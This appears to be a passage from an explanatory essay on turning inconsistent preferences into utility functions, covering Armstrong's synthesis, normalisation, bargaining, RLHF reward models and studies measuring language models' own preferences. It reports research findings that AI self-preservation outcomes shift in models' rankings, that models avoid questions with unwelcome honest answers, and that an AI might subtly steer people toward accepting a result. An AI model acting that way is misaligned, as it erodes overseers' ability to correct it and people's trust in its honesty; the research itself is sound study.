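The strengths for the bins are inconsistent, since 12 and 12 add up to 24 instead of 20. If the floor has a utility of 0, the correct bin a and the wrong bin −a, the formula for rubes sets a to minimise 20(20 − 2a)² + 2 × 12(12 − a)². This gives a = 10.46, which is between the 10 that the first comparison implies and the 12 that the other two imply. For bleggs, a is 8.60.

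The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, so the comparisons don't determine how utilities in the two sets of places relate. Armstrong's rule then gives both sets the same average utility, which makes a blegg worth +2 at the start of the belt and −2 once it has fallen off the end. Common sense suggests a range from 0 to −4 instead, because nothing in the robot's preferences makes a blegg on the belt good.

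The next step applies the robot's two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should count. The first moves every weight in the top three rows by 1 toward its counterpart, which gives 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. The second subtracts 2 from the weights in the bottom two rows, which reduces them all to 0 and removes the odd values for the belt. Applying the formula again gives about 9.84 for sorting a rube correctly and 9.22 for a blegg.

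With a weight of 1.5, the meta-preference for symmetry would have made these figures equal. Its effect also depends on Armstrong's decision to have meta-preferences add to and subtract from weights. If they multiplied weights instead, halving the two bottom rows would shrink the strange values for the belt but not remove them.

The robot can also have a meta-preference about the synthesis itself. Its answers vary with the wording of the questions, and it may want uncertain preferences to count for less. Reducing each weight by the standard deviation of the answers changes the two figures to 9 and 8.40. The final utility function lies between the adjusted and unadjusted versions, at a point that depends on how the weight of this meta-preference compares with a default weight for the standard process. The robot's preferences do not determine that default.

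### Values without a common unit

The robot's weights were all on one scale, but separate utility functions for, say, a person's career and her family life don't share a scale, because each has an arbitrary zero and unit. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* points out that shifting a function's zero doesn't affect which option has the highest total, but changing its unit can.

The units in which each view measures value can matter more than the person's confidence in it. Suppose someone is 99% confident that average happiness is what matters and 1% confident that total happiness is. She can create one person with a happiness of 2 or a thousand people with a happiness of 1 each, in an otherwise empty universe. Weighting average and total happiness by her confidence in each gives 2 for the single person and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 for the thousand. The thousand people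 score higher because the total view, which she almost completely rejects, uses larger numbers.

The usual remedy is to normalise the utilities, which means dividing each function by some measure of its spread. Min-max normalisation divides by the difference between the best and worst options, and mean-max by the difference between the best option and the average. Suppose a woman cares equally about career and family and is choosing where to live:

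| Home | Career | Family | Min-max total | Mean-max total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 5 | **1.50** | 2.92 |
| Town | 4 | 10 | 1.40 | **3.17** |
| Village | 2 | 9 | 1.10 | 2.58 |
| Island | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Min-max divides both columns by 10 and ranks the city first. Mean-max divides career by 6 but family by only 4, because most of the homes are fairly good for family life, so it ranks the town first.

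*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets these numbers. The min-max unit is what someone with only that value would pay to stop an enemy of the value from making all the decisions. The mean-max unit is what they would pay to avoid a random decision. Both units therefore depend on options that she won't choose. If the island is no longer available, min-max switches to the town, by 1.25 to 1. If the analyst lists the city twice, as two identical apartments, mean-max switches to the city. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* concedes that a "random policy" is not well defined, although its author had long favored mean-max.

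*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for equalizing the variance of each function, because this comes closest to giving every value equal influence. In the example, this method chooses the city. But listing duplicates changes this unit too. Armstrong studied several methods with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and they found none better than the others in every way. Min-max, which he called the "dumbest", had the most of the formal properties they wanted, including indifference to duplicates. An early version of Armstrong's synthesis was also sensitive to duplicates. In one case in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, adding trivial copies of some worlds reversed the ranking of two others.

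Armstrong applied min-max normalisation to the range of outcomes a person could bring about, from worst to best. A commenter objected that two people with identical values would then get different utility functions if one was more capable. The result also depends on when the normalisation is done. Suppose one value can be satisfied only today and another only by ten years of daily effort. Tomorrow the first will have almost nothing left at stake, so its unit will be much smaller. Armstrong therefore proposed normalising once, at a fixed time. The commenter replied that people would almost certainly regret this, which suggested to him that the idea was flawed.

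The analyst could avoid these conventions by asking the woman how much career success she would give up for more time with her family. Armstrong's agenda ultimately relies on such mental exchange rates. However, these rates include whatever errors people make with large quantities, such as caring little more about a million deaths than about a thousand. He had hoped normalisation would correct those errors.

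### Bargaining between values

Bargaining theory can combine values without a common unit. It treats each value as a separate party that has to agree with the others. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the parties choose the option x with the largest product of gains over a disagreement outcome d, which is what happens if they fail to agree:

[u(x) − u(d)] · [v(x) − v(d)].

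If disagreement leads to the island, the city scores 10 × 5 = 50, the town 40 and the village 18. Multiplying all the career scores by 100 would multiply each of these products by 100 and leave their order unchanged.

Nash also allowed gambles. A 2/3 chance of the city and a 1/3 chance of the town has expected utilities of 8 for career and 6.67 for family, so its product is 53.3, higher than for any home on its own. A weighted sum never ranks a gamble above all its possible outcomes, but this gamble ties for best under one particular weighted sum, 5 × career + 6 × family, which gives both the city and the town 80. In effect, Nash's method derives those weights from the available options and the disagreement outcome.

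Changing the disagreement outcome changes the result. Suppose she already lives in the village and will stay there unless a move would be better for both values. The city is then ruled out because it is worse for family life, and Nash's solution is the town, with no gamble. The analyst no longer has to set a unit but does have to choose the disagreement outcome.

Armstrong suggests a method between the two for preferences about the kind of person one is, such as being an honorable friend. It combines these preferences with a smooth minimum, which gives most weight to the least satisfied one. This requires a zero point for each preference as well as a unit.

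Shard theorists, who see human values as tied to particular situations, use bargaining to predict how minds develop. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts become a "shard" that affects later decisions in similar situations.

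Alex Turner, one of the theory's two originators, expects many minds of this kind to end up with a utility function. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. At work it daydreams about dogs, does its job badly and ends up with fewer of both. Both shards would do better under a common decision rule that prevented this, so an agent able to modify itself would tend to adopt one. This agreement resembles the pizza contract between John and David, in which each gave up a veto for mutual gain. Turner thinks the shards would reject a utility function whose foreseeable results look absurd by their present standards.

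A commenter asked what would happen if the shards, which need not be very intelligent individually, made a mistake, or if competition forced the agent to settle on a utility function too early. The bargain would also reflect each shard's influence at the time. Turner describes a shard as growing when acting on it brings reward, so someone who met more dogs than diamonds while growing up might end up with a different utility function.

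### What a better-informed self would want

Some proposals use what the person would want after a process of improvement, instead of combining what she wants now. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, while his volition, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B.

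*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the volition of humanity as a whole as the goal for a safe advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and keep the desires that converge. Yudkowsky presented this as a description of the objective. It gives no algorithm and doesn't specify how much people should learn, in what order, or how similar their desires must become to count as converging.

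In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched a more formal version. He defined a utility function as the output of a hypothetical calculation that precisely models a person deliberating with almost unlimited time and computing power and then writing the function down. This gives a definite mathematical target even if nobody can compute it. But the designer still has to specify the model of the person and the conditions in which the simulated person deliberates.

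Armstrong deliberately avoids such conditions. People will endorse almost anything after enough unusual experiences, so he disregards preferences that would appear only in situations far from ordinary life. A person's extrapolated volition enters the synthesis only if she now wishes to follow it, and that wish counts like any other meta-preference.

### When the person's picture of the world changes

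Learning more can also leave a preference without a clear meaning. An agent might want to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to translate the goal into the new theory's terms. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a way to do this for simple models with a finite number of states.

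He looks for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old ones and one back. Either map can send a state to several others with different probabilities. For each action, translating a state into the other model, predicting the result there and translating it back should give nearly the same prediction as working directly in the original model. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see. He chooses the maps that minimise the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

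In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best maps his program found match each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position maps to the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. Only the right end gets a utility of 1, as one would hope.

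Other goals are less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would give the five positions utilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if it wanted to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left end. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the original utility function doesn't determine which the agent wanted.

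De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. In the corridor example, the program found different solutions from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

Armstrong has worked on the same problem under the name of value extrapolation. In his toy model, the robot meets purple cubes, which are neither rubes nor bleggs. It could ignore them, treat each as a partial rube with a smaller reward, or sort them into a separate bin. All three policies agree with its preferences about red and blue objects. He would choose between them by the robot's meta-preferences, if any apply, and otherwise by how the learning algorithm generalises or by a default the designer sets. For human concepts, he suggests looking at what people associate with them. Someone who prefers "natural" products may care about health, tradition or pollution,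 which are easier to apply to an unfamiliar product than "natural" is.

Later, unrecognisable objects arrive on the belt, and the robot can press a button to stop them. A cautious robot that still has its penalties for objects leaving the room on the belt has a reason to press the button, since some of the objects might count as rubes. It has no such reason if its meta-preference has removed those penalties. A meta-preference that seemed only to tidy up the robot's values has therefore changed what the robot does in a situation it had never considered.

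### Meta-preferences that conflict

Meta-preferences can contradict each other just as ordinary preferences do. Armstrong combines them by the same method, starting from the highest level, so that each one affects only those below it. This requires an order, and some meta-preferences don't have one. Suppose a person wants to give less weight to wishes that she adopted to please others, and also less weight to wishes that come from pride. The first of these meta-preferences comes from pride, and she adopted the second to please others. Each has a weight of 2 and, as in the robot's case, subtracts its own weight from its target. Whichever one the analyst applies first keeps its weight of 2 and reduces the other to 0. Requiring the two weights to be consistent doesn't determine them, because any pair that adds up to 2 is consistent, such as 0.5 and 1.5.

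A single meta-preference can also refer to itself. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so it would increase its own weight. Armstrong's starting rules are meant to prevent such loops, but he leaves the general problem of self-reference open. The case that worries him most in practice is people's tendency to reject values because someone else has imposed them. If an AI tells a person "this is what you really prefer", the person will almost certainly disagree. He suggests involving people in the construction, and raises the possibility that an AI confident that a result was safe might subtly steer them toward accepting it. A commenter warned that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more.

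Giving meta-preferences priority needs a justification too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a woman who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious that the second has more authority because it is about the first, though most people would side with it. Armstrong's weights avoid automatic priority by letting a strong ordinary preference survive a weak meta-preference, but comparing the two requires a common unit for wanting something and wanting not to want it.

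Carlsmith mainly argues against the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He argues that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different values. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealised self has read the book, she should value her own interests, and if not, other people's. Before reading it she calls it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. There is no independent truth about her values to show which description is right.

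Requiring full information doesn't settle such cases. A fully informed version of a person would be so unlike her that she might not recognise its values as her own, and those values might depend on the order in which it learned things. Carlsmith also considers letting her present attitudes determine the procedure, but they may conflict, and she may be wrong about which procedure she would want on reflection. If her idealised attitudes determine it instead, the definition is circular, and almost any procedure can qualify, since someone brainwashed into new values will usually approve of the brainwashing. In another essay, Carlsmith doubts that an inquiry can work normally when its endpoint defines what is true.

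The different procedures might still agree on much. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can, so he can treat that desire as a mistake without choosing between those selves. Where they disagree, he concludes that the person has to decide for herself which of them to listen to, and that this decision partly creates her values.

### What a constructed utility function can guarantee

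Armstrong largely agrees that there is nothing to discover. He describes his utility function as constructed on the basis of a few arbitrary choices, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. One commenter concluded that once the designers have specified the procedure and the model of the person, an AI has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was why he wrote about synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

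This makes it hard to say what it would mean for the result to be wrong. Armstrong hopes that the choices won't matter much, because every reasonable version will avoid disasters. He argues that the synthesis includes the person's general preferences as well as her specific ones, so if some combination of her wishes about pain, autonomy and personal growth favored killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would counteract it. He adds that the future may contain enough resources to satisfy most of her values at once. Neither argument is a proof. In a weighted sum, enough opposing preferences can still outweigh a strong one. Armstrong says his greatest fear is that the method will become a series of patches that ends only when nobody can think of another problem.

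Armstrong also argued that if people can plainly see that an outcome is terrible, a very intelligent AI will see it too. A commenter pointed out that the synthesis was supposed to produce the utility function before the AI used it, so the AI's intelligence couldn't correct the synthesis. Armstrong clarified that he had meant only that if the ideal synthesis is a good account of what someone wants, a capable AI can approximate it without making errors that people would easily spot. He left the question of whether it is a good account to the rest of the agenda, which he said needed more research.

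The sharpest disagreement was about people with poor meta-preferences. The synthesis corrects factual mistakes but not bad values, so Armstrong accepts that a bigoted person will get a bigoted utility function. A commenter who thought there might be objective moral truths feared that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to reason about them. He said he would worry less if it were applied to a careful philosopher, but that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. That might produce better results, but someone else would have to decide whose meta-preferences deserve less weight.

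## Training and measuring AI systems with inconsistent comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots, people or other AI systems judge which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The fitting formula resolves any conflicts between judgements, and developers don't usually ask people about their meta-preferences.

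### What the fit does to a cycle

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts scores into chances of winning a comparison:

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely by minimizing a loss, the average of −log P over all the judgements, where P is the fitted probability of the recorded judgement.

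Suppose judges compare three answers, each pair equally often. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If the judges go through the three pairs once, A wins 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 comparisons on average, while B and C win 0.9 each. B and C therefore get the same score, and A's score is 0.41 higher.

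| Comparison | Recorded | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% |
| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

The developers would train the chatbot to give answer A, although C usually beats A. The scores don't reveal this conflict. Another group of judges might prefer A to B 60% of the time, prefer A to C 60% of the time, and split evenly between B and C. Their judgements contain no cycle but would produce exactly the same scores. The loss would also be the same, 0.68, because when all pairs come up equally often, it depends only on each answer's total wins. HodgeRank's leftover part would differ between the two groups. With Bradley–Terry, the developers would have to compare the recorded and fitted rates for each pair, which isn't possible if judges see each pair only once.

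### Differences that the data leave out

Cycles can arise because different judges want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited judgements, an equal chance of drawing each pair and no restriction on the scores.

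In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The information would then be worth 1.2 units on average but lose 80% of its comparisons.

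Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Bradley–Terry does recover it if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but that condition fails here because the grant is worth far more to some students than to others.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also reject an answer that beats every other. For example, most of the ten voters described earlier prefer A to each rival, but a reward model fitted to their votes would put B first.

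The survey also reports that Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig object to the comparison with voting because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and the data change as it learns. The Borda count depends on which answers are listed. In the three-answer cycle, B and C tie, but C moves ahead of B if the chatbot produces two nearly identical versions of A, and B moves ahead of C if it produces two versions of B instead.

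Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and sets

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. The mean-and-deviation version can't represent a cycle of majorities, since the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The categorical version can, like the three gambles that beat each other in a circle.

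They tested both on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models weren't told which. The researchers then checked how often each model gave a harmful answer a higher score than a safe one, using prompts designed to make chatbots break their rules:

| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
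|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its learned distribution, which penalizes answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Learning the distribution didn't help by itself. Judging by the low end suits this problem, but it wouldn't help the low-income students in the grant example. Even if the model learned the utilities exactly, this method would leave the grant out, because the worst value of mentioning it is −1 and the worst value of leaving it out is 0, relative to the other content.

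### Cleaning the judgements first

Developers can also remove cycles before they calculate any scores. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that act as judges. Several judges compare every pair of answers, and the method combines their verdicts into one graph with weighted arrows. It then uses a fast heuristic to break every cycle by removing a set of arrows with a low total weight (a feedback arc set). It ranks the answers by how many others each one still beats, directly or through a chain.

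In one experiment, the language model Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, and judge models picked the best. Removing cycles raised the average score by about 1.6 points, from 54.83 to 56.41 when three small models judged together and from 53.87 to 55.42 when the much larger Qwen2-72B judged alone.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the method recovers the true graph with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, if each judge reverses each true preference independently and less than half the time. The proof's lower bound on this probability guarantees nothing for three judges. With ten answers in a strict order and a 20% error rate, the bound stays at zero or below until there are about 100 judges. Language models may also share biases, which would violate the independence assumption.

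*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea during training. For each prompt, the chatbot writes a small group of answers and one judge compares every pair. A heuristic then orders the answers from both ends, putting those that nothing beats at the top and those that beat nothing at the bottom. When neither kind remains, it places the answer with the most wins minus losses next from the top. The method deletes every comparison that contradicts this order. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining comparisons.

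When GPT-5.2 judged groups of four answers to the same prompt, cycles appeared in 5.0% of groups, compared with 8.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, comparing their rewards with several alternatives, including Elo ratings, which are closely related to Bradley–Terry scores. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, their method scored 52.9 (±1.1) and Elo scored 52.0 (±1.1). The advantage was clearer on WritingBench, where their method scored 8.56 and Elo 8.32. The smaller Qwen3-8B also did better with their rewards than with Elo on both benchmarks, although another method narrowly beat theirs on WritingBench.

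Cleaning changes nothing in a group without cycles, but in a group with one it can produce rewards that the comparisons don't support. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, all three have as many wins as losses, so the heuristic has to start with an arbitrary answer. Starting with A gives rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, while starting with C gives 1 for C, 0 for A and −1 for B. Liu and colleagues justify the deletions with a model in which cycles come mostly from random errors. A consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer, creates no cycles, so cleaning doesn't remove it.

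### Giving up the single score

Another approach is to model the cycle directly instead of giving each answer a single score. A general preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first, so it can learn the rates of 80%, 70% and 60% as they are.

Such a model need not process every pair separately. In 2024 Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed giving each answer several coordinates. With two coordinates, the simplest case, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ, the same pattern that the CloseSort algorithm uses. The points A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.39) and C = (−0.61, −0.41) reproduce the three win rates.

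When people's preferences among answers form a cycle, there is no best answer to train a chatbot toward. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two chatbots. Both answer the same prompt, and each tries to give the answer people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither chatbot can do better by changing how it answers. Their algorithm repeatedly improves the chatbot against a blend of its current and original versions. The chatbot approaches the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes moving too far from the original.

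Without that penalty, the equilibrium for the three-answer cycle gives A one third of the time, B one sixth and C one half. Every answer wins half the time against this mixture. C is the most common answer, although Bradley–Terry tied it for last, because it beats A and rarely faces B, which beats it. If the chatbot always gave A, which has the highest Bradley–Terry score, a rival could win 60% of the time by always giving C.

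This approach also corrects two faults of the Borda count. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always selects it, so it selects A for the ten voters. Adding a second version of an answer splits that answer's share of the mixture between the two versions, without changing the other answers' shares.

In exchange, the developers lose the ranking. They have no utility function to inspect or reuse, and their chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The equilibrium can also exclude a widely liked answer because it narrowly loses to another. If one answer beats every rival 51% of the time, the equilibrium always chooses it, even when a second answer loses narrowly to it and beats all the rest 99% of the time. The equilibrium also doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because with only two options it always follows the 80% majority.

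### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers also use these formulas to measure AI systems' own preferences, meaning what the systems consistently choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times in each order, then fitted a mean utility and a variance to every outcome with the same normal formula as above. An algorithm focused the questions on outcomes that looked close in utility or had few comparisons so far.

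The researchers measured transitivity by estimating how often a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers measured completeness by how confidently a model favored one outcome over another. More capable models were more confident, and the utilities fitted to their choices more accurately predicted choices not used in the fitting.

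Low cycle rates are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem when the options range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, since most random triples contain obvious differences. A forced choice also can't reveal a gap in preferences. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference, and averaging the two orders did make the utilities fit better, but averaging would also turn a gap into an even split. Adding a few dollars to the $3,000, like the five cents on the fruit, could distinguish indifference from a gap, but a $7,000 increase is too large to do so.

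A model can also choose confidently without having complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios. Most models scored almost perfectly on completeness, but some of the high scorers didn't treat two identical portfolios alike. Transitivity scores were high, from 0.957 for the small model Qwen 3 (8B) to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's leading models.

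### Wording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. Placing long software-engineering logs before the questions also made little difference.

Changing the answer options had a larger effect. In one of its most widely discussed results, *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities equated one Japanese life with about ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether such rankings depend on forcing the model to choose. When models could answer on a five-point scale with a neutral middle, their scores for different countries were more uniform, but removing the middle point brought back a hierarchy. Part of the hierarchy may therefore come from how a model answers when it has no option to treat lives equally.

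*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which a model was supposedly working. Overall rankings stayed similar, but individual outcomes moved substantially, especially those about human life and the AI's own preservation. The amount of money equivalent to one life could nearly double between settings. When the setting was a school, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the setting was a vlog and for none in any other setting. A ranking from one neutral prompt therefore doesn't show how the same model will choose in a particular work setting.

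Amounts can conflict even when the setting is fixed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The researchers also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. After adjusting for the listed prices, that change should equal the difference between the amounts the person would pay for the two offers.

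No model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave answers that all fitted a single set of dollar values. After a least-squares fit, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers. An assistant that buys things for people could therefore choose differently depending on which kind of question its designer used. The models were guessing about someone else, so their answers don't show whether their own preferences are inconsistent.

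### Random noise or several orderings

Fitting a utility function treats any choice the function doesn't predict as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, which compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. If every option has one underlying score and the same kind of random noise, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, and keeping the wording and the order of the options constant didn't remove the violations.

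This result doesn't rule out the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 0.9 and 0 and almost no variation. B nearly always beats C, but A beats C only 63% of the time. The formula can't produce a cycle of majorities, but Chawla and colleagues found some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

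They propose that a language model switches between several consistent orderings, like the academic with three meeting places, and they fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to find these orderings. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human participants. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering.

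Switching between orderings can't fully explain the inconsistency, because the mixture kept only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, and its choices were inconsistent there too. Several orderings also don't always mean several sets of values. The mixture needed about 4.5 orderings to account for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives, which have a correct order. But if a language model acting as a judge does switch between standards, deleting its cycles as errors removes part of the basis for its judgments.

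### From choices to behavior

The main finding, that a utility function predicts a model's choices well, also holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back from fitting. Many of the outcomes differed only in the number of lives saved, which makes some comparisons easy, but the figure was still 92.1% for policies, which have no such count.

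In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. Cycles again became rarer as capability increased, although several models strongly favored whichever option came first or second. Nearly all the models preferred questions similar to what they write about when they can choose the topic, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

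Fewer of these models would count as having one ordering under a strict standard. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards. The looser one requires a model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90% of the time. A model that 70% of the time chooses A over B, B over C and A over C has no cycle and meets the looser standard, but it fails the stricter one.

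Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities affect how well a model works. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The same judges preferred work done under an explicit instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to produce better work that the judges could recognize.

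Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. That test, like the original questionnaire, asked the models to choose, but Zhou and Ackerman measured effort. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available, and a utility function might still predict what an AI agent does when its actions directly cause the outcomes.

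## Testing how much the result depends on the procedure

Anyone who turns inconsistent preferences into an ordering has to make choices that the preferences may not settle:

- **How to describe the options.** Splitting one option into two can remove a cycle without changing any answer.
- **Which distance to minimize.** The order that overrules the fewest comparisons need not overrule the least total strength.
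- **Which step comes first.** Breaking cycles before adding implied comparisons can give a different result from adding them first.
- **How to break ties.** A cycle of three equally strong preferences has three equally good repairs.
- **How to scale utilities.** From the same utilities for career and family, one scaling method recommended the city and another the town.

An analyst can find out how much these choices matter for a particular person by varying them and comparing the results.

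### The order of the steps

In the running example, a person prefers A to B with strength 7, B to C with strength 5 and C to A with strength 3. Suppose the analyst first adds every comparison that transitivity implies. A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so A ranks at least as high as C. By the same reasoning, B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B. Each option now ranks at least as high as both others, so all three are equal.

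If the analyst instead first breaks the cycle at its weakest comparison, C over A, transitivity adds only A over C, which gives the strict order A, B, C. niplav's stepwise algorithm breaks cycles first for this reason. The difference can be large in a long cycle. In the earlier example of ten options in a chain, where the person mistakenly put the last above the first, adding implied comparisons first makes all ten equal.

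### The choice of distance

*p-orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) connects three ways of measuring distance. Its method raises the strength of each overruled comparison to a power p, adds up the results, and chooses the order with the smallest total. When p is close to 0, every overruled comparison counts as about 1, so the method minimizes their number. When p is 1, it minimizes their total strength, as Kemeny's rule does. When p is large enough and no two strengths are equal, it gives the same order as Ranked Pairs, Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 voting rule. Ranked Pairs goes through the comparisons from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

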